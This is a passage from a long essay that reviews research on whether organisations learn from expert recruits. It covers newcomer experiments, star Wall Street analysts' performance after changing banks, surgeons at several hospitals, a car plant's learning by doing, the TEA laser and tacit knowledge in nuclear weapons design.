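| Generalist joins specialists | 4.5 | 8.2 | 3.7 |
| Specialist joins specialists | 4.2 | 8.2 | 4.0 |

In the first period, the type of newcomer made no statistically clear difference. In the second, generalist groups with a generalist newcomer made nearly twice as many boats as those with a specialist. In assembly-line groups, the two types of newcomer did equally well.

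Generalist groups joined by a specialist had the smallest increase in boats made between the two periods, and Wedel describes this as the worst case. But these groups still made slightly more boats than either kind of specialist group.

Generalists may have been better at persuading their new groups to adopt the better routine, but this seems to explain only a small part of their advantage. Each extra period in which a group used the newcomer's routine went with about 2.4 more boats in the second period. Groups with specialist newcomers seemed to adopt it less often, though the evidence for this difference was weak. Adjusting for adoption reduced the specialists' disadvantage in generalist groups only from 8.6 boats to 7.2. In the published article, Fahrenkopf and colleagues are suitably cautious, writing that generalists "may be" more likely to pass on knowledge.

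Another explanation is that specialists had to do an unfamiliar job after the move. Specialists who joined generalist groups reported the biggest change in their tasks, and adjusting for this cut their disadvantage by slightly less than half. They also reported less confidence in the suggestions they made to their new groups, though only 40 newcomers gave usable answers to that question.

Oddly, people leaving specialist groups at the halfway point had been more confident about meeting their responsibilities in a new group than people leaving generalist groups. Specialists may have lost confidence only when they saw how differently the new group worked. This is a guess, because different people answered the two questions.

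Random assignment makes this experiment stronger evidence of cause and effect than the patent studies, but the task lasted minutes and nobody's career depended on it. The "specialists" had done only one part of a simple job, so the experiment doesn't show that leading experts in difficult fields make poor teachers. It does give some reason to ask whether a candidate has done the whole of her new colleagues' job. A tester who has designed, run and written up tests may be easier to learn from than one who has only scored them.

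### From one head to many

Before colleagues can do without a recruit, they usually have to work with her, understand her explanations and have a procedure or tool they can use on their own. The order varies, and her knowledge can stop spreading at any of these points.

**Joint work.** A 2006 study of university inventions by Agrawal, cited by Fahrenkopf, gives some evidence of how much direct help matters. Transfer succeeded 13% of the time when the academic inventor took no direct part, and 84% of the time when the inventor spent more than 1,000 hours (about six months of full-time work) helping the recipient. The help may not account for the whole difference, because inventors may have given their time to the most promising projects.

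A recruit may end up working alone for mundane reasons. A manager may hire her to fill a gap and then leave her to fill it by herself because that is the quickest way to get the work done. If nobody else works in her area, she may have no natural collaborators. This is a drawback of placing recruits outside core areas, although Song and colleagues found such placement favourable to transfer.

A recruit may face this problem even if she has already worked with some of her new colleagues. Tandon, Ertug and Carnabuci (2018), in *How do prior ties affect learning by hiring?*, tested the effect of such ties among scientists in electronics and electrical goods, using patents from 1985 to 2000. The more of the hiring firm's scientists a recruit had patented with before she arrived, the less the firm used the knowledge she had that was new to it, compared with the knowledge she had that it had already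 used.

The firm was, however, more likely to build on what a recruit invented after joining if she had prior ties there. So recruits with prior ties may be better for extending existing work than for bringing in something different.

Colleagues can work beside a recruit for months without understanding why she does things the way she does. They may lack the background to follow her explanation, as Cohen and Levinthal would expect, or they may not think it worth the effort. A newcomer often has low standing in a group that has managed without her, and the group may reject her ideas because they came from outside.

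Fahrenkopf's dissertation includes a review of this research, written with Linda Argote. It cites experiments by Kane, Argote and Levine in which groups did not always adopt a newcomer's knowledge, even when it would have improved their performance. Groups were more receptive when they felt they and the newcomer belonged to the same larger group. Later work by Kane found that this shared identity matters most for ideas whose merits are hard to demonstrate. Choi and Levine found that groups with less confidence in their own performance were more willing to accept a newcomer's suggestions. An organisation that has just had a public failure might therefore learn more from a recruit than one that is confident in its performance.

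Being an outsider isn't always a disadvantage. Tandon and colleagues cite experiments by Thomas-Hunt, Ogden and Neale in which people paid more attention to unfamiliar knowledge when it came from someone without ties to the group. People without ties also put more emphasis on what only they knew. These results don't fit neatly with the findings on shared identity. Perhaps groups listen to outsiders but hesitate to act on what they say.

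Resistance can also arise without prejudice. *When do firms learn by hiring* uses a computer model in which individuals and their organisation learn from each other. In the model, firms took up new knowledge more slowly when their existing practices fitted together well, and persistent resistance could arise from this mutual learning alone. In a real firm, if a team's software, schedule and reports all assume one way of testing, a better test may make everything else worse until the team has changed those too. A model can show only that this mechanism is possible, but the mechanism would help to explain why firms that rely heavily on their own past work learn less from recruits.

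A recruit's written procedures and tools, such as reports and databases, can reach people who have never met her, but they leave out her tacit knowledge, including any checks she makes without thinking about them.

Fahrenkopf and Argote also cite work by Szulanski showing that knowledge is harder to transfer when people don't understand well why it works. Without that understanding, colleagues can't tell which steps of a procedure are essential and which are habits from the recruit's last employer, so they may follow it perfectly and still get a wrong answer when the situation changes. Tools have the same weakness if only the person who built them can repair them.

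**Use without the recruit.** Colleagues who have a procedure may still ask the recruit to carry it out. This is usually sensible on any particular day, since she is faster and makes fewer mistakes, but nobody else gets the practice. This may be one reason the recruit's own share of the use shrank so slowly in Singh and Agrawal's data. A manager could test whether colleagues have learned by asking them to do the next job without the recruit's help, while she is still there to correct them.

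### When the recruit leaves or the knowledge ages

How much time colleagues have to learn from a recruit depends on how long people stay. Slavova and colleagues cite median tenures of 11.6 years for men and 9.8 years for women in US chemical engineering departments. A colleague who needs three years to learn from a newcomer will probably have them in such a department, but would learn much less in a field where people change jobs every two years.

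Departures don't necessarily reduce the output of the people who remain. The departments in that study lost an average of 1.5 academics every two years, and the number of departures had no detectable relation to the output of the incumbents who stayed. But academics often run their own projects, so one professor's work can continue when another leaves. This is less true of a small team whose only experienced tester resigns. The study was also designed to measure the effect of arrivals, and only adjusted for departures.

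An organisation can sometimes keep learning from someone who has left. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* reports that after semiconductor firms lost employees to other firms, they became more likely to cite those firms' patents. Former colleagues may stay in touch, or the firm may pay more attention to where its people went. This could soften the loss if a recruit leaves. But more citations don't show that the firm kept what she taught it, because it can cite her next employer's new patents and still have nobody who can do her old job.

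Organisations may also lose knowledge they once used every day. Benkard's research on aircraft production found that a manufacturer's accumulated experience loses value over time, so an organisation can't assume it will still know how to use a recruit's method when it next needs it. A team that runs a particular test once every two years is especially likely to forget how.

The organisation's age may matter too. Tandon and colleagues list it among the factors that affect how well firms learn by hiring, citing a 2016 study by Jain. Research on other ways of learning from outsiders has had mixed results. Fahrenkopf and Argote cite a study by Baum and Ingram in which hotels learned from other hotels' experience up to the time of their founding but not afterwards. In a study by Darr, Argote and Epple, pizza franchises kept learning from one another throughout the period observed. Fahrenkopf and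 Argote suggest that the pizza makers' knowledge was mostly in their routines and staff, which are easier to change than technology or the layout of a building.

A method learned from a recruit can go out of date even if her colleagues remember it perfectly. She largely stops learning about her former employer's practice when she leaves, and her colleagues may learn nothing more about it once she has finished teaching them. Colleagues who learned only the procedure will probably need another recruit when the technology changes, while those who also learned the reasons for it have a better chance of working out the next version themselves.

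## Do experts perform as well after they move?

A recruit may not perform as well in her new job as she did in her old one, even if her colleagues learn a lot from her. A new testing team that hires for skill needs to know how likely that is. Portability is the usual term for how well a person's performance carries over to a new employer. It is hard to measure because two employers seldom judge the same person by the same standard. Wall Street's stock analysts are an exception, since their clients rate them every year, whichever bank they work for.

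### Wall Street's ranked analysts

An analyst at an investment bank typically follows the companies in one industry and advises large investors on what to buy and sell. Each year the magazine *Institutional Investor* asks those investors which analysts have helped them most. The investors score analysts on six criteria, including earnings estimates, stock selection, written reports and accessibility. The magazine gives more weight to larger investors' scores, then names a first, second, third and runner-up in each industry.

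In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) counted an analyst as a star if the magazine ranked her between 1988 and 1996. They found 1,052 stars at 78 banks; fewer than 5% of US analysts were ranked. A star who changed banks usually kept her industry and clients and rarely had to leave the New York area, so the change of employer was a likely reason for any change in her ranking. Of the people on Wall Street interviewed for the study, 85% thought that an analyst's performance didn't depend on her bank.

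The analysts' performance fell by about 20% on average after they moved, and it had not returned to its old level five years later. For example, Paul Mlotok, who followed international oil companies, fell from first in a four-place ranking in 1988 at Salomon Brothers to third the next year, when he moved to Morgan Stanley. But fewer than half of the analysts (46%) did poorly in their first year.

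*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008), the academic paper on these analysts, separates the moves by destination and by company. The shares in the table come from Groysberg and colleagues, who compared the six biggest banks with the other 72.

| Kind of move | Share of moves | Performance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| To a weaker firm | about 25% | Among the largest declines |
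| To a similar firm | 57% | A decline for two years |
| To a stronger firm | 18% | No significant decline |
| Alone | not given | Among the largest declines |
| With teammates | not given | No significant decline |

The average decline lasted at least five years, but this must be mostly because of the quarter of movers who went to weaker firms. The other three-quarters went to similar or stronger firms, and neither group shows a lasting decline. If movers as a whole were still 10% down in the fifth year, for example, and those who went to similar or stronger firms had recovered, those who went to weaker firms would be 40% down.

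The table suggests that an analyst's performance depends on at least two things besides her own talent: the people around her and the bank's resources. If talent were all that mattered, it would make no difference where she went or who came with her. An analyst who moves alone to a weaker bank loses both. One who moves to a similar bank gets equivalent resources but has to learn how to use them, which would explain why her performance dips for two years and then recovers.

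An analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank told Groysberg and colleagues that it took three days to get information that an assistant at Merrill would have obtained in under an hour. Some data available at Merrill did not exist at the new bank. At Sanford C. Bernstein, a research firm, salespeople took analysts' recommendations to clients and brought back the clients' decisions. An analyst who left that firm might reach fewer clients even though she kept all her knowledge.

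Analysts who moved to the biggest banks did no better than before, which is a little odd if resources matter so much, because having more of them should have helped. Perhaps the disruption of moving cancelled out the benefit. Also, an analyst who already ranks first can't rise any further.

Groysberg and colleagues also cite research on 2,086 mutual fund managers between 1992 and 1998, which attributed 30% of a fund's performance to the manager and 70% to the institution. Figures like these measure how much each factor accounts for the differences between funds in one sample. If every fund hires managers of similar ability, the manager's share will be small even though no fund could do without one.

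*Transferable skills?* (Groysberg, 2011) reports an exception to this pattern, finding that female stars often continued to do well after a move. Groysberg suggests that women had learned to rely more on their own abilities than on internal networks, which men often dominated, and that they chose new employers more carefully. Both explanations fit the idea that some performance depends on relationships inside the firm. The second also means that people may be able to avoid part of the decline by asking more questions before they accept an offer.

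### Would the stars have faded anyway?

Regression to the mean could explain why a top-ranked analyst's score falls, without any theory of teams and resources. An analyst's score in a given year reflects both her lasting ability and luck, such as a forecast that was more accurate than her analysis justified. Analysts at the top of a ranking have, on average, been luckier than most. That luck usually doesn't repeat, so their scores tend to fall the next year even if nothing about them has changed.

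The effect can be large. Suppose the average analyst scores 100, a star scores 150, and on average 40% of the gap between them is lasting ability. The star's expected score next year is:

100 + 0.4 × (150 − 100) = 120

That is a fall of 20% without a move, as large as the average fall in the study. The 40% is invented, and the true figure could be much higher, but the example shows that the size of the fall is not evidence of its cause. Nor is its persistence, because if the old level was partly luck, we wouldn't expect an analyst to return to it whether she moved or stayed. Mlotok ranked first before he moved, so his rank could only stay the same or fall.

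The best reply is to compare the movers with stars who stayed where they were, because regression to the mean affects them too. Groysberg and colleagues report that analysts who moved between similar firms did as well as the stayers from the third year on, which implies that they did worse than the stayers for the first two. Luck that has run out doesn't come back on schedule two years later, so a temporary dip looks much more like a cost of moving. (The comparison with stayers is fully fair only if the two groups had had equally lucky years. Banks that hired people straight after an exceptional year would have picked analysts with further to fall.)

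The differences between destinations also suggest that luck doesn't fully explain the decline. If it did, analysts who moved to stronger firms would have declined as much as everyone else, and they didn't. But firms and analysts choose each other, and they know things about an analyst's prospects that a ranking doesn't show. Balashov (2018) found that analysts who more often issued influential recommendations were more likely to move to a higher-status firm and less likely to drop to a lower-status one. So some analysts may already have been improving before they moved up, or declining before they moved down. The lasting decline after moves to weaker firms is therefore a less reliable measure of what the old bank contributed than the two-year dip after moves between equally strong firms.

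Groysberg and Nanda found, using the same panel of analysts, that stars were less likely than other analysts to move to another firm but more likely to start their own. Stars' ventures were also more likely to survive than those of other analysts. Founders leave most of their old bank's resources behind, so this is some evidence for portability, although stars may also find it easier to raise money.

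Another problem is that the ranking measures more than knowledge. Clients vote for analysts who have helped them, and a big bank can make its analysts more visible and easier to reach. An analyst who moves to a bank with a smaller sales force might lose votes even if her forecasts are just as good. IESE, a business school, describes research on analysts' moves from 1996 to 2007 that treated the same ranking as the best indicator of status in the field.

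Groysberg and colleagues defend the ranking by citing studies in which ranked analysts forecast more accurately and more often, and had more influence on share prices. The accuracy is good evidence of skill, but the influence on prices is weaker evidence because investors may react to a famous name. Klement, in *Stars are treated differently*, describes newer research by Ahroni and colleagues in which voters rewarded high-quality forecasts, but worries that a vote based on results can also promote people who were merely lucky.

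A high ranking might itself improve an analyst's performance. *Are stars opinions worth more* (2014) raises the possibility that lucky analysts win a place in the ranking and then get better access to the managers of the companies they follow, which improves their research. If so, an employer who hires a star is partly paying for the access that comes with fame. That access would not help a team that needs someone to spot a flawed test.

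The objections weaken the claim that moving ruins stars, but they don't show that an expert's performance depends on her alone. Judging by the analyst data, an established expert who joins a comparable organisation should expect to perform worse for a year or two, and the decline could well last longer if the new organisation lacks what she used to rely on.

### Surgeons who work in two hospitals

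At least a few months separate an analyst's old job from her new one, and a lot else may change in that time. She may be tired, or may have left because of a quarrel. Heart surgeons offer a cleaner comparison because some operate at several hospitals over the same period.

Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, used surgeons who operate at more than one hospital to test the common assumption that freelancers perform equally well wherever they work. A surgeon might have recently performed forty operations at one hospital and five at another. If practice improves only her own skill and judgement, all forty-five operations should help her patients at both hospitals. If it also teaches her how a particular hospital works, her patients should do better at the one where she has operated forty times.

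This design is strong because it compares the same surgeon's results at two hospitals in the same month, so her talent, training, age and total experience can't explain a difference between them. It also avoids the analyst study's problem with regression to the mean, because she wasn't selected for having just had an unusually good year at one hospital.

According to the study summary reprinted on the blog Healthcare Economist (2009), a surgeon's performance at a hospital improved significantly with the number of procedures she had recently performed there, but not with the number she had performed elsewhere. Huckman and Pisano also offer what they call preliminary evidence that the reason is familiarity with the hospital's assets.

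Differences between hospitals' patients may affect the results, since a surgeon may take her hardest cases to the hospital best equipped for them. She may also choose to operate more often where her patients already do well, so that good results lead to higher volume rather than the reverse. The lack of a significant effect doesn't show that practice elsewhere doesn't help, because the benefit may be too small or too variable to detect.

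Researchers also disagree about how much practice matters in heart surgery. Several studies between 2007 and 2009 found no substantial relation, over most of the range, between how many operations a surgeon performed and how the patients fared. If practice matters little in general, a surgeon gains little from it that could carry over to another hospital.

But other evidence supports the idea that some expertise is tied to the place where it was gained. *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience* followed 71 heart and chest surgeons through more than 6,500 procedures in the ten years after a new operation was introduced. Experience of the new operation improved performance more than experience of related operations, but it was also more specific to the hospital where the surgeon had gained it. The experience that looks most relevant to an employer may therefore transfer least, perhaps because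 a surgeon learns a particular operation with a particular team and set of instruments.

A surgeon who divides her week between hospitals may remain a visitor at the second one for years, whereas a recruit works full-time at her new employer and builds up local practice quickly. The surgeon studies are therefore more useful for showing that performance drops in a less familiar workplace than for estimating how long a recruit's drop would last.

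### Skill and habit at an insurance company

Analysts lose their old resources and surgeons lack local practice, but the experience they bring does no harm. Experience might do harm if it includes habits that don't suit the new employer. Dokko, Wilk and Rothbard (2008), in *Unpacking Prior Experience*, looked for this effect at the call centres of a large US insurer, which they call InsurCo. A senior manager there said the company had paid a premium for people from its competitors, and that they had turned out to be "the least successful".

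InsurCo charged high prices and promised good service in return. When a customer complained that an appraiser was late, one recruit from another insurer gave the customer the appraiser's phone number. That may have been normal at his old company, but his new manager thought he should have rung the appraiser himself and told him off. The recruit knew how to handle a claim but misunderstood what InsurCo meant by handling one well.

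Dokko and colleagues had the career histories of 771 applicants, 197 of whom InsurCo hired, nearly all as claims adjusters. They used the unsuccessful applicants to correct for how the company chose whom to hire. Each employee had a skill score, averaged over 11 areas of competence, and a separate annual performance rating from 1 to 6, which determined pay.

On its own, experience in the same occupation had no detectable relation to performance. But it went with higher skill, and higher skill went with better performance. Once the analysis held skill constant, more experience went with worse performance. With x for the natural logarithm of months of earlier experience in the occupation, the coefficients give:

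- **through skill:** 0.06 × 0.86 = +0.05 rating points for each unit of x
- **directly:** −0.06 rating points for each unit of x

A tenfold increase in experience, say from 3 months to 30, raises x by 2.3, so it adds about 0.12 points through skill and subtracts about 0.14 directly. Both effects are small, and they nearly cancel. These figures don't support the manager's remark that recruits from competitors did worst, but they suggest that InsurCo got little for the premium it paid.

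The benefit that earlier experience brought through skill also shrank the longer people worked at InsurCo, as the company's own training and practice caught up. The published coefficients imply that the link between earlier experience and skill was less than half as strong after four years there as after one. Dokko and colleagues expected the harmful direct effect of old habits to fade too, as people learned InsurCo's ways, but they found no sign that it did.

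I would be cautious about the habits, however attractive the explanation.

The analysis compares adjusters with the same skill rating. An adjuster who took ten years to reach a given rating is probably a slower learner than one who took two, and may be worse at things the rating doesn't measure. That alone could make experience look harmful once skill is held constant.

Dokko and colleagues found that experience in unrelated jobs had no harmful effect, which fits the idea that the harm comes from habits formed in similar work. This doesn't settle the matter, because a slow learner's years in unrelated jobs wouldn't show a harmful effect either. The harm from similar experience was smaller for employees whose supervisors rated them as adaptable, and it disappeared at the top of that scale. It was also smaller for those who felt that they fitted InsurCo's culture, though only 104 people answered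 that question. These two results favour the explanation from habits, but a supervisor who thinks well of an employee may give her high marks for both adaptability and performance.

The near-cancellation at InsurCo may help to explain a more general result. Florida State University's *Work experience poor predictor of future job performance* (2019) reports that Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues found only a very small relationship between people's prior experience and their performance at a new organisation. This could mean that experience is worthless, or that it helps some recruits and hinders others. In the second case, an employer would do better to find out whether a candidate's experience is likely to help or hinder.

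### How far do these jobs resemble research?

Groysberg and Nanda (2004) argued in *Can They Take it With Them?*, an early version of the analyst paper, that analysts look as much like free agents as any profession does, so if even their skills are partly tied to a firm, many other people's probably are too. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on analysts really being that independent. An analyst whose votes depend on a sales force may be less of a free agent than a mathematician who works on a laptop.

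MIT Sloan Management Review's *When 'Stars' Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* uses research on American football to argue that the nature of the job can determine whether a star does as well elsewhere. A player who kicks a stationary ball should adapt to a new team more easily than one who has to guess where a teammate will throw.

Research contains both kinds of work. A scientist who develops theories alone may lose very little by moving. One who trains large models depends on computing clusters, internal software and engineers who know why earlier runs failed, so she resembles the analyst who left Merrill Lynch. These comparisons are inferences, because researchers have no ranking or death rate that would show how well they perform before and after a move. The InsurCo result may apply less well to researchers, because a claims adjuster is supposed to do things the company's way,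 while an organisation may hire a researcher because she does things differently.

### Does it help to move the whole team?

If an expert's performance depends on her colleagues, an employer could try hiring them too. The analyst data give this idea some support. In *Can They Take It With Them?*, star analysts who moved with teammates showed no significant decline in performance in the short or the long term, while those who moved alone had some of the largest declines. Groysberg and colleagues report that these teams included salespeople and traders as well as other analysts.

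A team that moves together keeps its division of labour and its shared shorthand, and its members already know whom to ask about what. But the comparison with solo movers may overstate the benefit of moving as a team. A bank willing to hire six people at once has probably decided to invest heavily in that line of business, and an analyst whom five colleagues will follow to a new job may be a better analyst or a better boss. The bank's investment and her own ability would both help her after the move. Also, if few analysts moved with a team, their performance could have declined moderately even though no significant decline was found.

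Two banks tried something like this on a large scale after the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in February 1990. Arthur Kirsch, who had run Drexel's equity business, picked 70 professionals and took them to County NatWest Securities, the American arm of a British bank. Most of the stars left within two years because they could not rebuild their business there. Kirsch resigned in December 1992, and County NatWest stopped trying to become a major Wall Street firm. Barclays de Zoete Wedd, another British-owned bank, hired 40 of Drexel's analysts and salespeople in 1990. Within a year the operation had lost so much money that the bank asked the head of its equities division to step down, and his successor asked many of the recruits to leave.

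Groysberg and colleagues tell these stories as warnings, and they are only two cases, which began with a bankruptcy. Still, they suggest that experts need more than their colleagues. The people from Drexel still had one another but had lost the support of an established American bank. Moving together can preserve what a team knows but leave it without the reputation, systems and clients that made the knowledge profitable. This is also a reason to be careful about team moves that create a new organisation, as when a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic. Founders leave their old employer's infrastructure behind, though they don't have to fit into another organisation's.

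Hiring many stars from different firms is different from hiring an existing team, although the two can look alike on an organisation chart. Prudential Securities hired 30 senior investment bankers and 12 star analysts in five months of 1987, hoping to join the leading banks within four years. By 1988 it had stopped recruiting analysts and fired a quarter of the stars it had hired.

Even a successful recruit may not stay for long. About 36% of the analysts left the bank that hired them within three years, and another 29% left in the next two, so about 35% were still there after five years. The more jobs an analyst had held before, the more likely she was to leave, so a candidate who is easy to recruit may also be likely to move on. If an analyst needs two years to recover from the move and leaves in the third, the bank gets perhaps one year of her best work.

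Investors seem to have shared these doubts. When a bank announced that it had hired a star, its share price fell by 0.74% on average, which cost shareholders about $24 million. Star analysts earned $2 million to $5 million a year at the time, so the loss equalled five to twelve years' pay. Investors are unlikely to have expected one analyst to waste that much. Groysberg and colleagues suggest that investors also took the hire as a sign that the bank was about to overpay many other people. The fall in price is therefore better evidence of what hiring costs than of how much an expert's skill suffers.

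Buying a small company for its staff is another way to move a team. The buyer gets people who already work together, often with their software and equipment, so judging by the analyst data, their performance should drop less than if they were hired separately. They could be harder to keep, though. A recruit has chosen her new employer, but most employees of an acquired company have no say in the sale, and some may have joined it because they didn't want to work for a large organisation. If they leave one after another, the buyer also loses the working relationships that were its reason for buying a team. This is an inference from how analysts fared, and it would take data on acquired staff to show how often it happens.

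## What stays behind when an expert leaves?

Some of what an organisation has learned may be held in its workplace, for instance in the layout of a bench, a checklist or a file of old results. Even a team that moves together leaves that workplace behind, and an expert may be unable to take this knowledge with her even if she helped to create it.

### Learning that ends up in the factory

The best evidence of this comes from car-making. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, used detailed records from one carmaker's assembly plant to find out where the plant's learning was stored. The carmaker had just redesigned its cars, rearranged the line and given teams responsibility for tasks that individual workers used to handle, so the plant was more or less starting again. According to a summary of the study by Chicago Booth, the business school where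 Syverson teaches, defects per car fell by more than 80% in the first eight weeks. Later improvements were much smaller.

A second shift started seven weeks after the first. Its workers had trained by watching the first shift for a week. They were probably less experienced on average, because shifts go largely by seniority and most senior workers choose the first. Yet the second shift's defect rate was much lower than the first shift's from the beginning, and stayed lower all year. If people could learn the new work only by doing it, the second shift should have repeated the first shift's bad start.

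The plant's procedures help to explain this. Each team looked after five consecutive operations and wrote any problems on a whiteboard. About every two weeks, managers visited and decided with the team what to change, such as where the tools were kept or the order of the steps. Suppose a worker noticed in week two that people often fitted a bracket backwards, and by week seven the team had a clamp that held it the right way round. The second shift would then fit the bracket correctly without knowing it had ever been a problem.

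Two other findings suggest that the learning was mostly outside the workers' heads. Defects rose only slightly when experienced workers were absent. The same workstations tended to cause problems on both shifts, although different people worked at them. Levitt and colleagues conclude that the workers did not retain most of the knowledge, even though much of it had come from them.

The second shift's good start is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks. Some knowledge probably passed directly from worker to worker during the week of watching. The second shift's workers may also have had years of experience with earlier cars, in which case the result shows what the plant learned from a new model and is little guide to how a complete beginner would have done. Absences may have had little effect partly because the replacements were good. But if the improvement had come mostly from the first shift's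 own skill, it would be hard to explain why the less experienced shift did better from the start.

A rival that hired a worker from this line in week eight would get someone who knew five operations out of hundreds. She could recommend the whiteboards, which might be her most valuable contribution. But the rival's tools would still be in the wrong places, and she might not know which changes at her old plant had mattered.

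The plant's knowledge was also less useful for the next product. The carmaker later introduced two more models with similar bodies and engines on the same line, and each began with a high defect rate. Defects on the existing cars also rose for a while as staff turned their attention to the new ones. So a late entrant may have less to catch up on than it appears, if many of its rivals' improvements suit only earlier products.

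### Routines and who knows what

Some organisational knowledge is in routines rather than in tools or individual heads. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that organisations store much of their practical knowledge this way, and remember it by carrying out the routines. Each person has to know her own part and recognise the signals to perform it.

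Suppose a lab always tests a model before releasing it. An engineer sends the tester a version of the model, a reviewer notices when the scores look suspiciously good, and a manager knows whom to ask for a delay. If the tester moves to an organisation where nobody sends her the model on time, she may be as skilled as before and still get much less done. She could write down the steps for her new colleagues, but she has seen only her own part of the process.

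Nelson and Winter also thought of a routine as a truce between people whose interests conflict. Developers may accept a two-day delay for testing because they always have and because the testers have never asked for more time. A tester who leaves can bring her side of that arrangement to a new employer, but not the developers' side.

The best-known direct test of whether people gain from having learned a job together is an experiment by Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995). They taught people to assemble a radio, some in groups and some individually. A week later, everyone had to recall the procedure and build a radio in a group of three. People who had trained in a group stayed with that group, while those who had trained alone worked with strangers. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

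Liang and colleagues analysed videotapes of the groups and attributed most of the difference to transactive memory, a group's shared understanding of who knows what. One member might remember where the wires go and another the order of the parts. Each trusts the other to get it right, so none of the three members has to remember everything.

Moreland, Argote and Krishnan later tested whether group training worked better simply because people could correct one another's mistakes. They had some people train in groups and then build radios with people from other groups. These mixed groups did about as badly as people who had trained alone. An employer who hires three experts from three different teams puts them in a similar position.

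Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that laboratory and workplace studies since then have consistently found that groups with better transactive memory perform better. The workplace studies are harder to interpret, because a group's success may lead its members to trust each other's knowledge. The experiments avoid that problem, but the task was simple and group members had known each other for a week at most. If one training session can create useful transactive memory, a new team of experienced testers might develop its own quickly, at least for straightforward tests.

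### A laser that one person could build

How much of a technique one person can carry depends partly on the size of the job. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that worked at much higher gas pressure than earlier ones. Several could fit in one room, and the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and then at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

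Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. One British group built what they believed was an exact copy of a working laser. The copy didn't work, they couldn't tell why, and they gave up.

Collins explained many years later in Physics Today's *Q&A* that the lead between a large capacitor and the laser's top electrode had to be short. A circuit diagram shows that the two are connected but not how far apart they should be, so people who had only the diagram commonly put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. People who had visited a working laser had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor near the electrode, and built one like it.

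Anyone could have written "keep this lead short" on the diagram. This knowledge was tacit mainly because nobody had realised it needed saying, unlike a skill that can't be described at all. Later articles on the laser were more explicit, and one even listed manufacturers' part numbers. But when an American laboratory decided to follow that article, it began by telephoning the authors to check the measurements.

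The people who had built working lasers did not always know what mattered either. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossibly difficult. A third had filed the shapes roughly by hand, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimates that sharing this information could have saved about six months and £2,000. An expert recruit can likewise pass on unnecessary requirements with complete confidence.

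Still, hiring one person could work very well here. Someone who had already built the simplest version of the laser could build another in a few days. It was also possible to learn without hiring anyone. Of the twelve main transfers of knowledge that Collins mapped, only four involved a person moving for a long period, and the rest relied on visits and telephone calls. (He left out unproductive visits, so these figures don't show how often a visit was enough.) But no scientist succeeded with the help of a go-between who had never built such a laser.

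Scientists usually answered visitors' questions but often didn't volunteer more, and a visitor who didn't know that the lead mattered would not ask about it. Recruiting an expert might avoid this problem, because a colleague down the corridor has more chances to notice the mistake and more reason to mention it.

### A bomb that nobody could build alone

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) studied a much larger job, designing nuclear weapons. They recount in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, because the work would be too easy. The first plan was for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

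The British programme that followed is one of the closest things in history to a large test of learning by hiring. More than twenty members of a British mission had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles. They had to leave their written records behind, so they helped to compile a working manual from memory. MacKenzie explains in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that they hoped the manual would let Britain copy the American bomb without repeating all the work.

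The twenty people could list the components and explain the principle, but they had not seen everything that thousands had done. They also knew more about the finished object than about how to make it. For example, none of them knew how to make a crucible that could safely hold molten plutonium. In 1944 the British had expected to need fewer than 400 people for all their atomic research. By the start of 1952 the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them working on weapons. The intended copy took five years, longer than the original, and the team had to change the design along the way.

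Missing knowledge explains only part of the delay. Britain also had fewer resources for producing the nuclear material, and other parts of the government were reluctant to release skilled staff. The Soviet team took four years, with a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs but nobody who had worked on the American project. Britain was slower even though it had veterans of that project. The comparison can't show how much those veterans contributed, because Stalin gave the Soviet project enormous priority. Without them, Britain might have taken even longer.

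Designing the weapons remained a collective skill decades later. American designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi in interviews that a newcomer with a relevant background in physics took five years to become useful, and perhaps ten to train fully. One had tried to write a classified textbook containing everything a designer needed to know, but couldn't. Younger designers learned by working alongside older ones, who also reviewed their proposals and interpretations of test results. A rival that hired one excellent designer would therefore have lacked the colleagues who caught that designer's mistakes.

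### Can an organisation lose what it knew?

If knowledge depends on practice and on people who learn from one another, it may disappear when the practice stops. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if nuclear weapons design stopped and the designers had no new generation to teach, the weapons would have been uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense". The documents would survive, but anyone who wanted to build a weapon again would have to redo much of the original work.

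The United States voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons for about three years from 1958. During the pause, designers relied more on computer programs, and towards the end some senior staff left. One designer remembered that "you start[ed] to believe your calculations", and that the young believed them even more once the older people had gone. This suggests that an organisation might become more confident in its written tools as it loses the people who know when not to trust them.

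A second American weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore in 1952, also provides some evidence. Its cleared staff could read what Los Alamos had written down, but only a small minority had designed such weapons before, and the two laboratories didn't get on well. Livermore's first two tests failed, and it had no success until March 1955. These failures don't clearly show that documents convey little, because Livermore had deliberately tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos, and an experienced team might also have failed.

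MacKenzie acknowledges, however, that other countries' first nuclear tests all seem to have succeeded, most of them without much personal contact with an earlier programme. Those countries recreated the knowledge for themselves, and knowing that it could be done helped them a good deal. Related industries can also keep some of the skills alive. The designers' testimony may not be impartial either, since some of it was part of a campaign against a nuclear test ban that would have threatened their work. But MacKenzie points out that the minority in the laboratories who supported a ban did not deny the importance of tacit knowledge.

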